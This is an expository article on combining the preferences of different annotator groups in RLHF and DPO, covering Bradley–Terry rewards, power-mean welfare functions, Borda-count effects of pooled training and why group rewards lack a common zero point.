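# Aggregating the preferences of distinct groups into one reward model for AI alignment

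## Reward models, DPO and social welfare functions

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word in a vast body of text. After this training it can continue almost any document, good or bad, so developers train it a second time to give answers that people want. Nobody can fully define a good answer, but people are fairly good at saying which of two answers they prefer. The best-known method for this second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), therefore has annotators compare pairs of answers. A program learns a score that predicts their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

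A reward model usually gives a response the same score for everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. This does little harm on tasks where people mostly agree. Where judgments differ across backgrounds and cultures, the single score still resolves the conflict, but by a rule nobody chose.

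Developers can instead record which group each comparison came from, learn each group's preferences separately, and then merge the results into one model using an explicit rule. They might maximise the groups' average utility, the product of their utilities, or the utility of the worst-off group.

This work belongs to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that can represent diverse human values and perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism in models. Overton pluralistic models present the whole range of reasonable answers, steerable ones take on a requested perspective, and distributional ones give each answer as often as a reference population would. A recent survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), still uses this division. Combining the preferences of different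 groups requires another kind, which *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes as pluralism in a collective-decision sense, in which an explicit rule chooses one policy for everyone.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a preference comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record consists of the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, and doesn't show how much better the preferred response was.

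To get from such records to numbers, researchers assume that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that people choose the higher reward more often, though not always. The usual version is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. With a gap of 0.5, the response with the higher reward is chosen about 62 percent of the time, with a gap of 1 about 73 percent, and with a gap of 5 more than 99 percent. One way to derive the formula is to assume that an annotator perceives each reward with a random error and picks the response whose perceived reward is larger. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the sigmoid gives the exact choice probabilities.

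Fitting the reward is then ordinary statistics. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer, which would output words, developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

over the dataset. This is the first of the two steps of RLHF.

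Both formulas depend only on differences between rewards. Suppose the responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding ten to each gives 11, 10.5 and 10, which predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two sets. The added amount may even vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent when they differ by some function f(x) of the prompt alone, and prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, enough data lets us recover the gaps between the rewards of different responses, but not their overall level. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that fixing the reward of one reference response makes the reward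 unique, but the analyst has to choose that value by convention.

### Training the policy

The second step changes the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, the model is a policy, written π(y|x). Its state before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π puts more weight on responses that were rare under π_ref. The number β sets the price of that drift. (Conventions differ: Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse, so that a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

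Drift is penalised because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, a policy can move towards strange responses that happen to get high scores, or collapse onto a single response.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form, and everything about DPO follows from it. Fix a prompt x and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

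where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, there to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression for r back into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum is π*, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

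If the rewards are again 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives A about 51 percent of the time, B 31 percent and C 19 percent. With β = 0.1 it gives A more than 99 percent of the time. Adding ten to every reward would change neither result, because the extra factor also appears in Z(x) and cancels. For a single reward, then, the missing level affects neither the predicted choices nor the policy.

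A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x), so developers approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov and colleagues describe this process as complex and often unstable, and they developed their own method to avoid it.

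### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the rearranged equation above, which expresses a reward through its own optimal policy. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Subtract the rewards of two responses and it drops out. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives the probability of a human choice in terms of policies only:

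P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

So there is no need to fit a reward first. Developers can fit the policy directly, by minimising the average of

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

over the recorded comparisons. It is the same loss as before, with β log(π/π_ref) standing where the reward stood. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger for pairs that the current policy has in the wrong order.

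In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO worked at least as well as PPO. When summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat human-written reference summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. Those models are small by present standards, but the algebra behind DPO does not depend on model size.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls β log(π/π_ref) the *induced reward* of a policy, meaning the reward for which that policy would be optimal. DPO is reward-free in the sense that it trains no separate reward model, but its policy still has an induced reward, which anyone can calculate from π and π_ref. In the example with β = 1, the probabilities of 51, 31 and 19 percent give induced rewards of about 0.42, −0.08 and −0.58. The gaps of 0.5 are unchanged, but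 every reward has shifted by −0.58, the usual constant for the prompt.

DPO and two-step RLHF thus have the same optimal policy if a single Bradley–Terry reward generated the comparisons. That assumption is doubtful when the data come from several groups.

### Groups and what a policy is worth to them

A group here is a set of people whom the analyst treats as having one reward function. Shirali and colleagues work with user types because a separate reward for every individual would need more data than anyone has. Zhong and colleagues work with parties, which are persistent sources of preferences that may be single people or whole stakeholder groups with many annotators, and they assume that each comparison is labeled with its party. In both cases, giving a group one reward function is a simplification, since its members also disagree with each other.

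Here r_g(x,y) is the reward of group g, where g runs from 1 to G. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons to train a single policy rather than a separate model for each group. First, the user's type is often unknown when the model answers. Second, on matters of truth or safety, an answer that most people accept may be better than one tailored to each user's taste.

The *group value* of a policy is the reward it earns for a group on average, over prompts and responses:

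V_g(π) = E[r_g(x,y)].

Every policy therefore has a list of values, one per group. If one policy is better than another for every group, the choice is easy. Usually it is better for some groups and worse for others, so someone has to decide how to weigh the gains against the losses.

Economists and political theorists have long studied preference aggregation under the name of social choice, but RLHF fits their framework only loosely. Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare the two in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. Voters in an election can rank every candidate on a short list, whereas RLHF annotators each see a handful of the endless possible responses, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig distinguish the problem of generalising from the available comparisons from that of aggregating across people who disagree, and argue that RLHF researchers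 have worked almost exclusively on the first.

### The family of welfare functions

A *social welfare function* W turns the list of group values into one number to maximise. Most of the work on language models draws on a single family of them, the power means. Give each group a weight w_g, with the weights adding up to one, and choose an exponent p no greater than 1. Then

W_p(V₁, …, V_G) = (w₁V₁^p + … + w_G V_G^p)^(1/p).

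The formula is undefined at p = 0, so its limit is used there instead, which is the product of the values, each raised to the power of its weight.

- Utilitarian welfare (p = 1) is the weighted average.
- Nash welfare (p = 0) is the geometric mean. With two equally weighted groups, that is the square root of the product.
- Egalitarian welfare (p = −∞) is the smallest value, whatever the weights.

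If one policy gives two equally weighted groups the values (1, 0) and another gives them (0.5, 0.5), both policies average 0.5, so they have equal utilitarian welfare. The geometric mean is √(1 × 0) = 0 for the first policy and √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for the second. The minimum is also 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the second policy scores higher on both measures.

| Welfare function | p | Values (1, 0) | Values (0.5, 0.5) |
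|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Egalitarian | −∞ | 0 | 0.5 |

The average can also come down firmly on the unequal side. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, contrast (3, 0) with (1, 1): the average favours the first by 1.5 to 1, and the minimum favours the second by 1 to 0. They also prove that for a fixed list of values W_p never falls as p rises. For (1, 0) it is 0.5 at p = 1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0 from p = 0 downward. Lowering p marks inequality down, and p works as a dial for how much. (Some papers turn the dial the other way. Sorensen and colleagues, who propose benchmarks that model each member of a jury separately, write the exponent as 1 − α, so that a higher α means more aversion to inequality.)

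p is limited to at most 1 because, with a larger p, maximising W would mean taking from one group to enrich another that is no worse off. With p = 2, for example, the values (1, 0) score about 0.71, while (0.5, 0.5) scores only 0.5. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, shows that p below 1 instead favours transfers from better-off to worse-off groups. At p = 1, a lossless transfer leaves welfare unchanged.

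Egalitarian welfare favors any transfer that raises the minimum, however much the other groups lose. For example, moving from (1, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.21) takes 0.5 from one group to give the other 0.01. This counts as an improvement under egalitarian welfare because the minimum rises, even though the geometric mean falls from 0.45 to 0.32 and the average from 0.6 to about 0.36. Critics have long objected that the egalitarian rule ignores everyone except the worst-off and that the utilitarian rule ignores who gets what. Nash welfare sits between the two, but it still never leaves a group at zero when an available alternative gives every group more than zero.

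Pardeshi and colleagues justify using power means by pointing to a set of axioms that only this family satisfies. Among other things, a gain for one group should never lower welfare, swapping the groups' names should not matter, and multiplying everyone's values by the same number should not change the ranking. These requirements are reasonable, but a slightly different set leads to the Gini family, where a group's weight depends on its rank from best-off to worst-off. The axioms for power means also don't determine p, or the weights once a developer gives up treating all groups alike. Those are moral choices, which Zhong and colleagues separate from the statistical task of learning the rewards.

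Every member of the family except the average and the minimum needs non-negative values, measured upward from a meaningful zero. Otherwise, two groups at −1 would have a product of 1, the same as two groups at +1, and a fractional power of a negative number may not be a real number.

### Two groups, three responses

Zhong and colleagues open their paper with an example in which two equally large groups face one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The first group has the rewards used above, and the second has the same rewards in reverse order.

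| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Think of A as a blunt answer, C as a very gentle one and B as something in between. A policy that always gives A has the group values (1, 0). Always giving C yields (0, 1), and always giving B yields (0.5, 0.5). So the comparison in the welfare table was really one between A and B. Utilitarian welfare is 0.5 for all three responses and offers no reason to choose. Nash and egalitarian welfare both pick B out of the three. (A policy that gives A half the time and C the other half also has the values (0.5, 0.5), so group values alone do not separate the compromise from a coin toss.)

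Choosing a response is easy when the rewards are known. In practice, developers have only comparisons, and they must answer three questions to turn those into a policy.

Standard RLHF and DPO pool the two groups' comparisons and fit one reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group prefers A to B 62 percent of the time and the second group 38 percent, so the pooled rate is 50 percent. The other two pairs also split evenly, so the pooled data look like those of a population with no preferences. A fitted reward always combines the groups by some rule, and the question is which one.

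Another option is to keep the group labels, fit r₁ and r₂ separately, and combine them with a welfare function. This works if the function is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the group rewards plus a constant. With a product, a minimum or any other non-linear rule, it can fail even with unlimited data, because each fitted reward includes its own arbitrary additive constant.

DPO is appealing because it doesn't require a separate reward model. But the welfare functions above need each group's reward as input, and a single DPO run on pooled data induces only one reward. The last question is when a method like DPO can still reach the policy that a stated welfare rule would choose, and what information it would need about who made each comparison.

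## What one reward model learns from pooled groups

Suppose a developer records every comparison in the A/B/C example but not who made it. The pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so the reward that best fits them gives A, B and C equal scores. RLHF with this reward, or DPO on the same comparisons, leaves the reference policy unchanged. More annotators would only make the estimate of the even split more precise.

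Under utilitarian welfare nothing is lost, because the three responses tie on average. But a developer who wanted B, the Nash or egalitarian choice, could not identify it. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a single comparison per person cannot distinguish an evenly divided population from one in which nobody cares. Any response will do if nobody cares, but in a divided population B is the only one of the three that gives both groups something.

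The example is unusually symmetric. In most pooled data, some responses beat others, and the fitted reward ranks them by a definite rule.

### The average of sigmoids

If group g supplies a share w_g of the comparisons, the pooled choice probability is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Σ_g w_g σ(r_g(x,y₁) − r_g(x,y₂)).

The single fitted reward generally isn't the groups' average reward. The two would match if the average of the sigmoids equaled the sigmoid of the average gap, but the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. Once a group is nearly certain of its choice, a stronger preference barely changes the sigmoid's value.

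Suppose one group rates y₁ four points above y₂, and a second group of the same size rates it one point below. The average gap is 1.5, which would correspond to y₁ winning 82 percent of the time. But the first group chooses y₁ 98 percent of the time and the second 27 percent, so y₁ wins 63 percent of the pooled comparisons, and the fitted gap is only about 0.5. The fitted gap is smaller than the average because the first group's preference is four times as strong as the second's, but its choices are only about twice as far from an even split.

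A single reward function can always fit the pooled preference rate between two responses, but it may not be able to fit the pooled rates among three. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference in their rewards, so the log-odds of the third response beating the first must equal the sum of the log-odds of the second beating the first and the third beating the second. Shirali and colleagues suggest a test case in which two equal groups give three responses the rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). In the pooled data, the second response beats the first with log-odds of 1, and the third beats the second with log-odds of 1.42. The third should therefore beat the first with log-odds of 2.42, but the pooled figure is 2.40. The discrepancy is small, but it proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry groups need not follow a Bradley–Terry model.

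The mismatch between pooled preferences and any single reward can also be large. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider pooled preferences that form a cycle: y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each two thirds of the time. Three equal groups with the firm rankings y₁ > y₂ > y₃, y₂ > y₃ > y₁ and y₃ > y₁ > y₂ would produce this pattern. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08, whereas reward gaps around a cycle always sum to zero. The best-fitting single reward scores all three equally.

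A bigger reward model does not fix this. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from responses that the model's internal features do not distinguish, and richer features reduce it. The other comes from pooled preferences that no reward can fit, and richer features can increase it because they expose more cycles in those preferences. On real preference data, total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They extend the analysis to DPO.

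### Ranking by Borda count

When no reward fits exactly, training settles for the closest one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that means for RLHF, and Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO. Both methods rank responses by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. Fix a prompt, and let D(z) be the share with which response z turns up as a candidate for comparison. The Borda count of y is its expected win rate against such a candidate,

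B(y) = Σ_z D(z) P(y preferred to z),

where P is the pooled probability over all people and a response ties with itself.

The proof is short. With unlimited data, training minimises

−Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y preferred to z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Now vary r(y) and hold the other rewards fixed. The derivative is

D(y) Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z)],

which must be zero at the minimum for every y. It follows that

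B(y) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The fitted reward therefore reproduces each response's overall win rate, even where it mispredicts individual pairs. The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The same argument applies to DPO, with the induced reward β log(π/π_ref) in place of r.

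Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that a single Bradley–Terry reward had generated the data. In that case the Borda ranking and the reward ranking are the same, and pooling does no harm. The proof above does not use this assumption, so it also covers groups that disagree.

The link between pooled training and the Borda count assumes that each response can get its own score, independent of the others. Real reward models score all responses with shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a model whose rewards are linear in fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator finds worse. The Borda count is therefore the target of pooled training, but an actual model may not reach it.

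The Borda count settles disagreements by favoring broadly acceptable responses. If people always choose the response they rate higher, it is equivalent to converting each person's rewards into percentiles and averaging them, so very strong feelings count for little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, US federal aid for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

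The result can differ from plain majority rule. In another of their examples, 60 percent of people rate response F at 10 and the rest rate it at 0. Response G gets a 3 from 90 percent of people and a 1 from the remaining 10 percent, all of whom rate F at 0. Everyone gives H a 2. F has the highest average (6, against 2.8 for G and 2 for H) and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But G beats H by 90 to 10, which with equal sampling gives G a Borda count of 0.60, above F's 0.57. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like aggregation, which can rank another option above one that wins every head-to-head contest.

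F's supporters also have an incentive to lie, because if they marked G as worse than H, G's count would drop to 0.40 and F would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling does rank responses by average reward when people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, under a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions describe random error fairly well but groups poorly, because groups typically agree about most responses and clash over a few.

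### How sampling and noise change the winner

The Borda count is defined in terms of D, so the ranking depends on which responses the developer showed annotators. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equal groups of Bradley–Terry annotators.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The average favours y₂ regardless of how the data were collected. In direct comparisons, y₂ narrowly beats y₁, by 50.2 to 49.8 percent, but y₁ beats y₃ 57 percent of the time and y₂ beats it 52 percent of the time. This is because group 2 rates y₁ one point below y₃ and so picks y₁ over y₃ fairly often, whereas group 1 rates y₂ three points below y₃ and hardly ever picks y₂ over it. Every additional comparison with y₃ therefore raises y₁'s Borda count relative to y₂'s. If y₁ and y₂ are sampled equally often, y₂ has the higher Borda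 count when y₃ makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses, but y₁ has the higher count when y₃ makes up 4 percent.

The calculation already assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample would not fix the problem. Changing the sampling or the amount of noise in people's choices can change which response leads, even though neither affects anyone's rewards. With equal sampling, y₁ leads, but if annotators choose more randomly, so that all reward gaps count for half as much, y₂ leads again.

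Language models make this sensitivity hard to avoid, because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Each paraphrase adds to the weight of its answer in D. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of paraphrases in a dataset depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered responses as on what people like.

The second example from Shirali and colleagues concerns the length of summaries, with three equal groups and equal sampling.

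| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average and the highest Borda count. Two of the three groups mildly prefer it to a short one, and two mildly prefer it to a long one, which just outweighs the remaining group's strong opposite preference in each comparison. Its fitted reward is only 0.013 higher. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO would produce the medium summary 36 percent of the time, whereas a policy trained on the average reward would produce it less than 2 percent of the time.

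Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity, which is right if the goal is the highest average. But if the numbers are taken at face value, the medium summary is the only one that gives every group more than zero, so it has the highest Nash and egalitarian welfare of the three. Pooled training favors the compromise here but not in the A/B/C example, and nobody chose either outcome deliberately.

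Many developers also replace the annotators' split votes with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, under which a response scores one point for every rival it beats by a majority, however narrow. In the summary example, the medium length wins each of its contests with 50.3 percent, but after majority labelling it would appear to win them unanimously.

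### Evidence from surveys and trained models

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center polls to test whether such reversals occur with real disagreements. In one poll, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Of these respondents, 45 percent leaned Republican, 48 percent leaned Democratic and 7 percent leaned toward neither party. The researchers estimated each group's reward for each answer from the share of the group that gave it, assuming that people choose an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

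The top answer by average reward was "not at all likely", which was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of the unaffiliated. The top answer by Borda count was "not too likely", although it was only the second or third choice in every group. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

The researchers selected this question as an illustration, and an answer about one's own next car differs from a preference between two chatbot responses. Their count across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys better shows how common the effect is. A change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them, or 20 percent, and the top answer in 136. In most questions the Borda count and the average agreed, perhaps because pooling matters where groups differ, and the political groups often gave similar answers.

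Siththaranjan and colleagues studied reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The two groups here differ in their instructions, but a reward model trained on all the data faces the same problem as one trained on two populations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each half of the data and on both together. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

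The helpfulness model did so 52 percent of the time, the harmlessness model 4 percent and the combined model 25 percent. Any mixture of the two aims would probably fall in between, so these figures aren't specific evidence for the Borda count. A small synthetic experiment in the same paper does provide such evidence, because the learned reward closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average.

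With the original labels, the combined model could infer from the prompt which standard applied, because the harmlessness annotators had mostly seen prompts that invited harm. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. Pooling does less damage when the prompt indicates which group's standard applies.

Shirali and colleagues also relabelled the same dataset with three simulated groups, one each preferring long, short and medium-length texts, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the pooled choices. The reward model ordered 89.6 percent of test pairs as the average reward would, while the DPO policy did so for 67.4 percent. Both methods have the same Borda target, so pooling alone cannot explain the gap, and some of DPO's errors must come from training.

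### Why anonymous data cannot reveal the average

No algorithm can reliably recover the average reward from the same anonymous comparisons, because populations with different averages can produce the same data. Suppose 90 percent of people rate y₁ at 0.5 and y₂ at 1, while the other 10 percent find y₂ offensive and rate it at −10, against 0.5 for y₁. The average rating is 0.5 for y₁ and −0.1 for y₂, yet y₂ wins 56 percent of the pooled comparisons. It would also win 56 percent in a population without groups where everyone rates y₂ higher by 0.24, and there y₂ is better on average. Any algorithm must rank the two responses the same way for both populations, so it is wrong about one of them.

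Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every nonlinear link between rewards and choices. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the reward gap, the average probability would determine the average gap, but with a sigmoid it does not.

Shirali and colleagues prove a stronger statement. For any continuous model of choice, with at least two responses and two groups, no algorithm can use anonymous comparisons to learn how the responses rank by average reward, even if it only has to do slightly better than guessing.

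1. Take any population and any number k greater than 1. Multiply everyone's rewards by k, and then add indifferent people, who rate all responses at zero, until the original members make up only 1/k of the total.
2. The average reward of each response is unchanged, because the factor k and the share 1/k cancel. The correct ranking is the same as before.
3. As k grows, nearly all comparisons come from indifferent people, who choose at random. With k = 100, no response can win more than 50.5 percent of the time against another. In the limit the data are coin flips.
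4. This works whatever the correct ranking was. An algorithm that beats guessing for every population would therefore have to name each possible ranking with more than its chance probability when fed the same coin flips. Those probabilities would add up to more than one, which is impossible.

The argument relies on a few people with enormous rewards. If rewards have known limits, pooled comparisons do limit how much average welfare a policy can lose, by an amount that the theory of distortion bounds. But the basic ambiguity remains under any such limit, because the 56 percent example requires only one strongly offended minority.

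Anonymous data also cannot, in general, show where the disagreement lies. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a spread of values for each response instead of one number, so that contested responses stand out. Ranking responses by the pessimistic end of the spread cut the jailbreak rate from 25 to 13 percent. However, Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no estimator of the usual kind, which minimises a sum of losses over the data, can reliably recover how much the reward gap between two responses varies across groups. The spreads therefore depend partly on the model's assumptions, such as that the values of different responses vary independently. Several repairs to DPO instead use some of the missing information about annotators, such as pairs of comparisons made by the same person.

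### What changes when the annotators change

If a pooled model follows whoever supplied the data, changing the annotators should change the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). In their study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs. People who rated the same pair disagreed roughly 85 percent of the time.

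Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equally large sets of ratings from different groups. They scored the results with GPT-4o-mini, whose scores had matched those of human experts 85 percent of the time in an earlier check.

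Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and White participants' ratings gave an advantage of 0.046 over Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. These effects are statistically clear but modest, and choices about how to process the ratings had larger ones:

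| What varied | Setting | Toxicity relative to the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| | Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority voting discards. The unanimous setting is weak evidence for this because, with so much disagreement, it also discards most of the data. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is better evidence. Both reduce each pair to a single label, but averaging reflects how strongly the minority felt, and it did almost as well as keeping everything.

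The last experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together and compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to the others in a group of responses to the same prompt. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO.

The study measures these outcomes with one judge and one standard of toxicity, so a lower score does not mean that women, conservatives or Black participants would themselves prefer the resulting model. The researchers did not estimate how much each group would value each policy. Raters within the same demographic group also disagreed about toxicity, with agreement of only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A developer who fits a separate reward for each group would therefore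 still pool people who disagree.

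## Why group rewards have no common zero point or unit

Suppose the developer keeps the group labels and fits a separate reward to each group, with so much data that every difference between rewards is exact. In the A/B/C example, the fit for group 1 may be 1, 0.5 and 0, or just as well 2, 1.5 and 1, because comparisons do not fix the overall level. These two versions lead to different choices when a non-linear rule combines the groups' rewards.

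| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, with 1 added | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the original rewards, the product and the minimum both picked B. After adding 1 to group 1's rewards, both pick C, which group 1 likes least. The added 1 makes group 1 appear well off under every option, so both rules favour group 2. The sums stay tied because the constant raises all three by the same amount.

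A smaller constant moves the optimum part of the way. Let the policy give A with probability t and C otherwise. B can be left out because each group values it as much as an even mixture of A and C. Adding c to group 1's rewards makes the group values t + c and 1 − t. For any c between 0 and 1, the product and the minimum both peak at t = (1 − c)/2, so the best policy gives A half the time when c is 0, a quarter of the time when c is 0.5, and never when c is 1. Adding the constant to group 2's rewards moves the optimum towards A instead. Every mixture of A and C is therefore the Nash and egalitarian optimum for some pair of rewards that fits the data perfectly.

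The training loss doesn't depend on the constant, so in practice its value comes from accidents of training, such as each reward model's random starting weights. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Only its average over prompts matters if the developer applies the welfare function to expected values, but each prompt's constant matters if the welfare function is applied to single responses.

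### Only weighted sums survive

Shirali and colleagues consider a function f that combines the rewards the groups assign to a response, r(y) = (r₁(y), …, r_G(y)), into one number. They prove that if f ranks the responses in the same order for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons, then f must be affine. This rules out the minimum and the Nash product.

The proof assumes that each group has its own free constant, that the responses are varied enough for their rewards to fill a whole range of values, and that f is continuous or monotone. In outline:

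1. If the rewards r(y) fit the comparisons, so do r(y) + c, where c is any list of constants, one per group.
2. The difference in f between two responses should therefore not depend on c. That means f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁) for some function ψ, where r₁ and r₂ here stand for the two responses' lists of rewards.
3. Setting c = −r₁ gives f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r) for every list r.
4. Putting this back into step 2 gives ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ), which is Cauchy's functional equation.
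5. The only continuous or monotone solutions are linear, so f is a weighted sum plus the constant f(0).

Step 2 requires slightly more than a stable ranking. The exponential of the sum is not affine, but it ranks responses the same way as the sum, whatever the constants are. A stable ranking therefore only requires f to be an increasing function of a weighted sum. However, a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the gaps between the responses' combined rewards as well as their order. If the policy must stay the same, step 2 holds as written and f has to be affine.

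Economists had proved the exact version decades earlier. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) reviews this work, which grew out of Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. Arrow let a social ranking depend only on how each individual ranks the options, and found that only a dictatorship then satisfies a few mild conditions. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed starting from numerical utilities instead, which allows for comparisons between people. An explicit axiom then specifies which changes to the numbers should leave the social ranking unchanged. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider such richer information the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result.

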